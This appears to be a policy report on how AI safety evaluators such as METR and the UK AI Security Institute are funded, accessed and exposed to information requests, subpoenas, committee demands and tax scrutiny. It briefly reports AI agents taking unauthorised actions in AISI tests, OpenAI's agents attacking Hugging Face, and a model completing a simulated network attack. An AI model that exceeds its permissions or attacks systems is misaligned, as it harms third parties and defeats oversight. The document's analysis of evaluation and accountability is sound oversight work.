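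METR was part of the Alignment Research Center until late 2023, and Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the centre in 2022. The centre also did theoretical research, so it is not clear how much of the money paid for evaluations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares did not go to his organisation, but Good Ventures is its founding partner, so it could still have benefited indirectly.

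Protos reports that METR recently announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos doubled this to get an annual figure of $142 million, which may be misleading if some pledges cover several years. METR could answer most of the criticism by publishing how much each large donor gives. If Good Ventures and the groups it supports provided 5 per cent of the money, METR could do without them, but hardly if they provided half.

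METR is not on Anthropic's payroll, despite the charge that it is. It does not accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction, and it states in its conflict of interest policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. METR does benefit from free use of models, though. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, but METR acknowledges that it also uses this access for its general research and engineering.

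METR's reports are some evidence that it can criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). METR published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. In November it criticised another of Anthropic's risk reports, weeks before the company's shares went on sale to the public.

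Bass would probably not accept this evidence. He expects METR to protect Anthropic, but he also thinks that frightening findings help the whole network raise money. On that view, a mild review shows that Anthropic has captured METR and a harsh one adds to the alarm that helps METR raise money, so no METR report could count against his theory. The May review is better evidence because it criticised Anthropic's reasoning rather than just saying that AI was dangerous.

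SE Gyges, a more careful critic, based much of the argument on METR's own disclosures. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quoted METR's statement that it worked in a research centre that also hosted staff from AI companies. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Staff also move between the funders and the evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, for example, worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy before she joined METR.

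Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and no authority of its own. METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, unlike that of the bank supervisors to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators. Regulators place those supervisors inside banks, and the banks cannot send them away. This objection is the strongest of the criticisms, and it would still apply if METR had no link to Moskovitz's money.

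On 17 September the Washington Examiner published Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, which extended the argument about money to organisations that warn the public about AI. The Tarbell Center acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors do not control its reporting. Readers of that reporting have good reason to want to know about the funding, but they cannot tell from it whether METR's measurements are right.

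None of this is organised pressure. The critics wrote articles and posts, which METR was free to ignore. There is no public evidence that anyone with a stake in the outcome paid for them. If a rival of Anthropic had paid for them, they would be funded criticism. No congressional committee seems to have taken up Bass's call for an investigation.

### Dismissals, subpoenas and foreign money

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed staff for reasons that remain in dispute. If a company fired a safety researcher for an unwelcome finding, that would be serious, and perhaps a more effective form of pressure than many information requests. But an employer's power over its own staff is a different problem from outsiders using legal procedures against a researcher, and it mainly raises questions of employment and whistleblower law.

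The Federal Trade Commission reportedly plans to subpoena third parties in its investigation of AI companies. The public does not know whether they include evaluators, who would be an obvious source because they may hold test results for unreleased models. A subpoena for those results would be ordinary oversight if the agency wanted to learn what a company had known about its product, though it could burden a small nonprofit heavily.

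Members of Congress also sent letters in 2026 about foreign money and opposition to data centres. The letters concerned advocacy groups, so they are not evidence of pressure on evaluators.

### The British Parliament and the redacted report

AISI is part of the British government, so MPs can ask ministers about its work. In January 2026 the technology department received a written question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their newest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered twelve days later that the government does not give a running commentary on testing. The question was reasonable and put little burden on the institute. The refusal kept the public from learning a basic fact about how well the voluntary system was working.

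In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). AISI had no legal power to require it to.

MPs then took an interest in METR's work. On 5 November METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic was speeding up its research, based on interviews with staff and about eleven weeks of internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

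Readers could not see much of the evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to remove non-public information from the published version and METR to say how much the omissions mattered. METR complained that Anthropic had removed much of the most informative material. The missing parts included signs of algorithmic progress, an analysis of what might slow development, and projections of future results, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

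Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. He also said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

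Both of his reasons are plausible, and the second is a real concern, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could do harm. But they justify hiding the details only from competitors. Independent analysts checked the Six Cities air pollution data under a confidentiality agreement, and a few outsiders could read METR's full report on similar terms. Anthropic also had a financial interest in deciding what to remove, since it was about to sell shares to the public.

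METR agreed to the terms in advance, so the redactions are not organised pressure either, but they restrict an evaluator more directly than any of the letters from Congress. Anthropic kept a similar right when it gave six METR employees desks and internal access in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business. Faisal reports that Byrne asked for the full report, or other access to the missing material, and for the basis of each redaction. He set a deadline of 4 December. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly by the end of November.

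The letter was part of an inquiry into AI that the committee had opened in September. The committee had already questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nine days before the letter, it published a report calling for a regulator that could require independent checks of companies' safety claims. It had heard that evaluators have no guaranteed access to models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

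Byrne's letter was ordinary oversight, and more carefully framed than most of the congressional demands on climate scientists. He asked about one document, offered an alternative to handing it over, and wrote to Anthropic, which had removed the evidence, rather than to the researchers who had gathered it. A Commons committee can formally order a witness to produce papers, but the House has no effective modern penalty for refusal, so much depends on whether Anthropic wants to cooperate.

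METR would benefit if the committee's request succeeded, because others could then check METR's findings. But Anthropic chose to let METR see its internal data, and it may show METR less next time if it expects Parliament to ask for whatever METR writes.

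## Which protections would cover AI safety evaluators, and which would not?

No law protects AI safety evaluators as a group, so their protection depends mainly on who employs them. A government institute must answer information requests but rarely has to fear a company's subpoena. A private evaluator generally doesn't have to answer such requests but may have to fear a subpoena. Neither has a general right to test a model, and a developer can usually end their access without going to court.

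### Three kinds of evaluator

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government, so anyone can ask for its records. AISI also looks to contractors for some of its research and testing, as shown by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's tender notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. The Freedom of Information Act covers records that a contractor holds on a public body's behalf, so anyone could still request the results. In July 2026 the government announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office would then probably answer any new request.

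In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so the federal Freedom of Information Act covers it. The act's exemption for confidential business information should protect most of what developers give CAISI. But CAISI also tests models that anyone can download, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and nobody supplied those in confidence. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use an exemption for personnel rules to withhold data on how far an explosion at a weapons store would reach. American agencies therefore have no general exemption that lets them withhold information just because it is dangerous. CAISI might have to classify a transcript of a working cyberattack to keep it secret.

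University groups face the same information laws as other academics. Many test released models without an agreement with the developer, so they can publish without its approval, but they must follow the terms of service for ordinary customers.

Information laws affect private evaluators, such as METR or Irregular (a company that tests models for OpenAI), only through papers that public bodies hold. METR deals with AISI and the European AI Office, so both bodies probably hold papers about its work.

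The entries below on AISI and American subpoenas are inferences from general law, as no such case seems to have arisen.

| Tool | Government institute | University group | Private nonprofit or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Yes, with exemptions for security, research and business secrets | UK universities and US public universities, with research exemptions | Only for papers in a public body's files |
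| Legislator's question or letter | Yes; a minister or the agency answers | Yes; reply usually voluntary | Yes; reply usually voluntary |
| Subpoena in a US lawsuit | CAISI, under its department's rules; AISI could claim immunity as part of a foreign state | Yes, in the US | Yes, in the US |
| Congressional subpoena | CAISI, but hardly AISI | Yes, in the US | Yes, in the US |
| Loss of US tax exemption | No | Private universities | Nonprofits |
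| Loss of access to unreleased models | Yes, where access is voluntary | Yes, if it has any | Yes |

### What differs from tobacco and climate research

R.J. Reynolds made Paul Fischer's life miserable, but it could not stop other people from showing children pictures of Old Joe. An AI developer, however, can prevent a test by withholding the model, unless anyone can already download it. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes a complaint about developers that evaluators "have to stay on their good side", which the speaker blamed for short testing periods and limited access.

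Anthropic declined to let AISI test its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026, a month after AISI caught agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro could not find out why Anthropic had declined (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra despite the same findings, so there is no good evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, but nothing would have stopped it from doing so.

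A second difference is that contracts can restrict what evaluators publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies. The companies had no editorial control, but they could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed. Michael Mann responded to critics by publishing his code, but METR may therefore be unable to publish the data behind a disputed result.

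Some results are also dangerous to publish. CyberScoop reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to their models, the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and ways to attack the models. Climate researchers can avoid many requests by publishing their data in advance, but evaluators can do this for only part of their work.

A few funders support much of the AI safety field, so pressure on one large funder could affect several evaluators at once, whereas a tobacco company had to target researchers one at a time. Nobody is publicly known to have tried pressuring an AI safety funder in this way.

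### An information request for test transcripts

In April 2026 AISI published the results of a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Suppose a journalist asks for all ten transcripts to check how much the testers helped the model.

AISI could find ten known files in minutes, so it could not refuse on cost. A request for every transcript it holds would be easier to refuse. In March 2025 someone asked for four ministers' prompts to ChatGPT and similar systems, along with the answers. In its *Response* (2025), DSIT refused under section 14, which covers vexatious requests, although it did not accuse the requester of bad intentions. It said the material was bulky and probably contained exempt parts scattered throughout. The same would be true of thousands of test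 transcripts. DSIT suggested a narrower request, and *New Scientist* had recently obtained the ChatGPT history of a single minister, Peter Kyle.

For the ten transcripts, AISI would have to rely on what they contain. It would probably use several of these exemptions.

| Section of the Act | What it might protect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 22A, research | Records from a testing programme that continues | AISI must plan to publish a report, and release must be likely to cause harm |
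| 23, security bodies | Anything supplied by an intelligence agency | None; AISI need not weigh the public interest |
| 24, national security | Steps that an attacker could copy | AISI must weigh the public interest |
| 41, confidence | Technical details supplied by Anthropic | AISI's own observations of the model may not count as supplied by Anthropic |
| 43, commercial interests | Anthropic's methods and the design of the test | AISI must weigh the public interest |

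Section 24, the national security exemption, seems the most likely to protect the attack itself. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister told a select committee chair that the institute would focus on risks with security implications, including cyberattacks. That makes it easier to claim that the institute's records concern national security.

The Information Commissioner seems to have published no decision on AISI's test records, but DSIT's decisions on other requests give some idea of the arguments. In April 2025 someone asked for the papers on ministers' meetings with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others. Eight weeks later, DSIT's *Response* (2025) released some of the material and relied on seven exemptions, including sections 23, 24 and 43. DSIT argued that hostile readers could combine harmless-looking details with public information, and that companies would be reluctant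 to deal with a department that published their secrets.

Both arguments would be stronger for AISI, which tests dangerous abilities and depends on companies' goodwill. But the argument about goodwill could justify withholding anything a developer objects to. A developer might stop cooperating because a transcript embarrassed it, for example, and that would be a bad reason for a public body to keep the transcript secret.

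The Information Commissioner is likely to accept some redactions on security grounds. In the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), he let DSIT redact parts of a report connected with the 2024 general election. DSIT had at first withheld the whole report, but the complaint led DSIT to release the other parts during his investigation. The case then went to a tribunal.

Requests about how the institute is run have done better. In September 2024 someone asked who would attend AISI's San Francisco conference, which later drew Senator Cruz's letter, and what it would cost the public. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) provided some of the information within a week. A consultancy's request revealed that DSIT had run no trials under an agreement with OpenAI seven months after signing it, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026).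 How broadly a request is worded also matters. The culture department refused, because of the cost, to provide all its past and present agreements with a long list of companies, including Anthropic (DCMS, 2025).

AISI would therefore probably withhold most of the transcripts. The journalist would have a better chance of getting answers to questions about them, such as which step each failed attempt reached and whether a tester had stepped in. Those answers would help the journalist check the published claim without providing instructions for an attack.

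### A subpoena for letters to a developer

Suppose an AI company files a lawsuit in the United States accusing a rival of exaggerating the safety of its model. The company subpoenas a nonprofit evaluator, which isn't a party to the lawsuit, for all its correspondence with the rival over three years, including a private report and the discussions about what to redact.

Under the federal rules, the evaluator can object in writing within 14 days, or sooner if the subpoena sets an earlier deadline. The company then has to ask a judge to order disclosure, and the judge must protect the evaluator from significant expense. The rival also has most of the letters and, as a party to the case, has to hand over relevant documents, so a judge would probably tell the company to look there first. That would not protect the evaluator's internal drafts or its notes on the redactions.

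A confidentiality clause would not block the subpoena, though the contract might require the evaluator to warn the developer, which could then object. The evaluator could also cite *Cusumano v. Microsoft*, which protected two academics' confidential interviews. It could argue that developers will stop sharing internal data with an evaluator whose files end up with a competitor. But that ruling does not bind courts in California, where METR is based, and the company suing may have a strong need for a report that contradicts its rival's claims.

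A compromise is likely. The judge could limit the order to the report and the letters about it, and let only the company's outside lawyers and experts read the sensitive parts. That would protect secrets better than release under an information law, but the evaluator would still need a lawyer from the first day.

### A committee's demand for an unredacted evaluation

In November 2026 Liam Byrne's Commons committee asked Anthropic for the material missing from METR's report on how fast the company was speeding up its research. If Anthropic refused, the committee could ask METR instead, but it could not realistically compel METR, which is in California. If METR handed over the material voluntarily, it would probably break its contract and might lose access to Anthropic's data.

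AISI would differ because its staff answer to ministers, so a minister would decide what to give the committee. The minister could cite the same "commercial and security sensitivities" that Parallel Parliament records in the January answer about which models AISI had tested. The committee could offer to take the evidence in private.

A congressional committee could do much more to METR. The Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists planned inquiries into companies such as Nvidia and Google. A private contract is no defence against a congressional subpoena. METR might even prefer a subpoena to a voluntary request, because confidentiality agreements often forbid voluntary disclosure but allow disclosure that the law requires. The committee could then publish the material,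 including anything dangerous in it.

So far, members of Congress have sent their questions to the developer. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The *Oversight Letter to OpenAI* from Rep. Greg Casar's office cited incidents that AISI and Irregular had found, but did not ask either of them for documents. Asking the developer is better, because the developer has the original records and the evaluator does not have to choose between answering Congress and honouring its contract.

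Independent reanalysis under a confidentiality agreement, as in the Six Cities study, would suit Byrne's request. The committee and Anthropic could agree on three analysts with no stake in the company, who would read the full report and say publicly whether the redactions hid anything that would change METR's estimate. The Six Cities reanalysis took three years, and these analysts would have to work much faster because the estimate would be out of date by then.

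An evaluation under restricted access can be fast. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They published a 91-page report in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report said so. Such a statement places little burden on the developer, but readers have to trust METR, and Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to reveal as much as it did.

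### Safe harbours for testing

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking developers for a legal promise not to sue researchers and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief by the letter's organisers, explains that the leading companies' terms of service forbid much of this testing. They bar researchers, for example, from trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards to find out whether it would help someone threaten national security.

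In 2022 the Justice Department gave security researchers some protection by saying it would no longer bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. CyberScoop describes how HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding software flaws, tried to extend the idea to unintended behaviour in AI systems. HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January and promised faster and safer research, but it sells testing services and has an interest in saying so.

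Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, an organisation states that it authorises such research and won't take legal action over it. This would help a university group that tests a chatbot without permission. It would not bind the journalist, the company with the subpoena or the committee, because none of them made the promise. It also does not oblige a developer to provide an unreleased model.

### Auditor registers and audit laws

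California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, deals with "independent verification organizations", bodies that would assess AI systems (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it creates the country's first framework for independent assessments of AI's safety risks (his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). An earlier version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have set up a state commission to write the standards for auditors. Illinois also passed an AI audit law in 2026.

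A separate Californian bill would create a register of AI auditors. It would bar them from taking a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing a company if they have any "interest or relationship" likely to impair their independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. The state could investigate violations and remove auditors from the register.

This rule would give METR and its critics a common standard. The critics could argue that METR's free use of models and its staff's friendships with AI company employees count as such a relationship, and an agency would have to decide. But a register would also create a new way to put pressure on evaluators, because a developer that disliked a report could file repeated complaints and force the evaluator to defend its registration.

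Registration would probably not keep an evaluator's papers out of a lawsuit either. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to let a company's auditors withhold their working papers from the tax authorities, because auditors owe a duty to the public as well as to the client. A judge could apply the same reasoning to an AI safety evaluator.

Requiring developers to accept audits would change more. In July 2026 six House members from both parties proposed a bill that would make developers of the most powerful models submit them to auditors accredited by the Commerce Department (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*). If Britain had such a law, Anthropic could not have released Mythos 5.1 without an independent test. An evaluator could also write a harsh report without losing all future access, though a developer that chooses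 its own auditor could still pick a lenient one next time. The American bill would also make evaluators depend on a government department for accreditation.

### Whistleblower laws and funding

California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects employees of large developers who assess safety risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. It does not seem to cover the staff of outside evaluators. AB 1405 would fill part of this gap by forbidding registered auditors to retaliate against their own whistleblowers. If Anthropic's redactions hid a serious danger and METR had registered as an auditor, METR could not fire an employee for reporting the danger to the authorities. This ban applies to the auditor, so it would not stop Anthropic from ending METR's access.

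Money would help most with the subpoena. A fund supported by several foundations, or by the government, could pay a lawyer to object within the 14 days. If it also paid for the evaluator's ordinary work through multi-year grants, no single donor could easily punish an unwelcome finding. Critics and companies can both accept a jointly funded body, as they did with the Health Effects Institute, which organised the Six Cities reanalysis. But public money would open some of the evaluator's records to information requests.

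Publishing rules on conflicts of interest, as METR already does, costs less. If an evaluator also published how much each donor gives, it could argue in the lawsuit that the company needs no further documents about the evaluator's funding.

### Tax-exempt status

Most American nonprofits pay no federal income tax, and their donors can usually deduct their gifts. An evaluator that lost its exemption would owe little tax if it spent nearly everything it raised, but it could lose donors, and private foundations would have to supervise their grants to it more closely. METR refuses money from AI companies, which makes it more dependent on donations. A for-profit evaluator has no exemption to lose but may need AI developers as customers.

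On 27 August 2026 the *New York Post* reported that Treasury officials were planning to revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups, including the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center. A group of senators then wrote to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Frank Bisignano, asking for the reported "blueprint" and the names of the officials behind it (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Bisignano had testified earlier in the year that the president's statements about his critics did not influence the IRS. The senators did not mention AI evaluators, and no evaluator is publicly known to have had its tax exemption reviewed in this way.

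Tax law would give an evaluator some protection. Section 7217 of the tax code makes it a crime for senior executive branch officials to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. One exception lets the Treasury Secretary make a written request as a result of a change in tax policy, and the senators asked whether Bessent had used it. Section 6103 restricts which officials may see a taxpayer's files.

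The ban has large gaps, however. It covers the president, the vice president, their staff and most of the cabinet, but not members of Congress, who may write to the IRS about any nonprofit. A developer or a blogger can also send the IRS a complaint. The ban is enforced only if an IRS employee reports the request and federal prosecutors, who work for the same administration, bring charges. The statute gives the nonprofit no right to sue, although it can challenge a revocation of its tax-exempt status in court afterwards.

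A serious complaint also deserves an answer, because a nonprofit is not allowed to serve its founders' private interests or campaign for candidates. An evaluator can more easily show that a complaint is baseless if it keeps its testing separate from any lobbying and records who decided what to publish. Donors may still hesitate while the IRS investigates.
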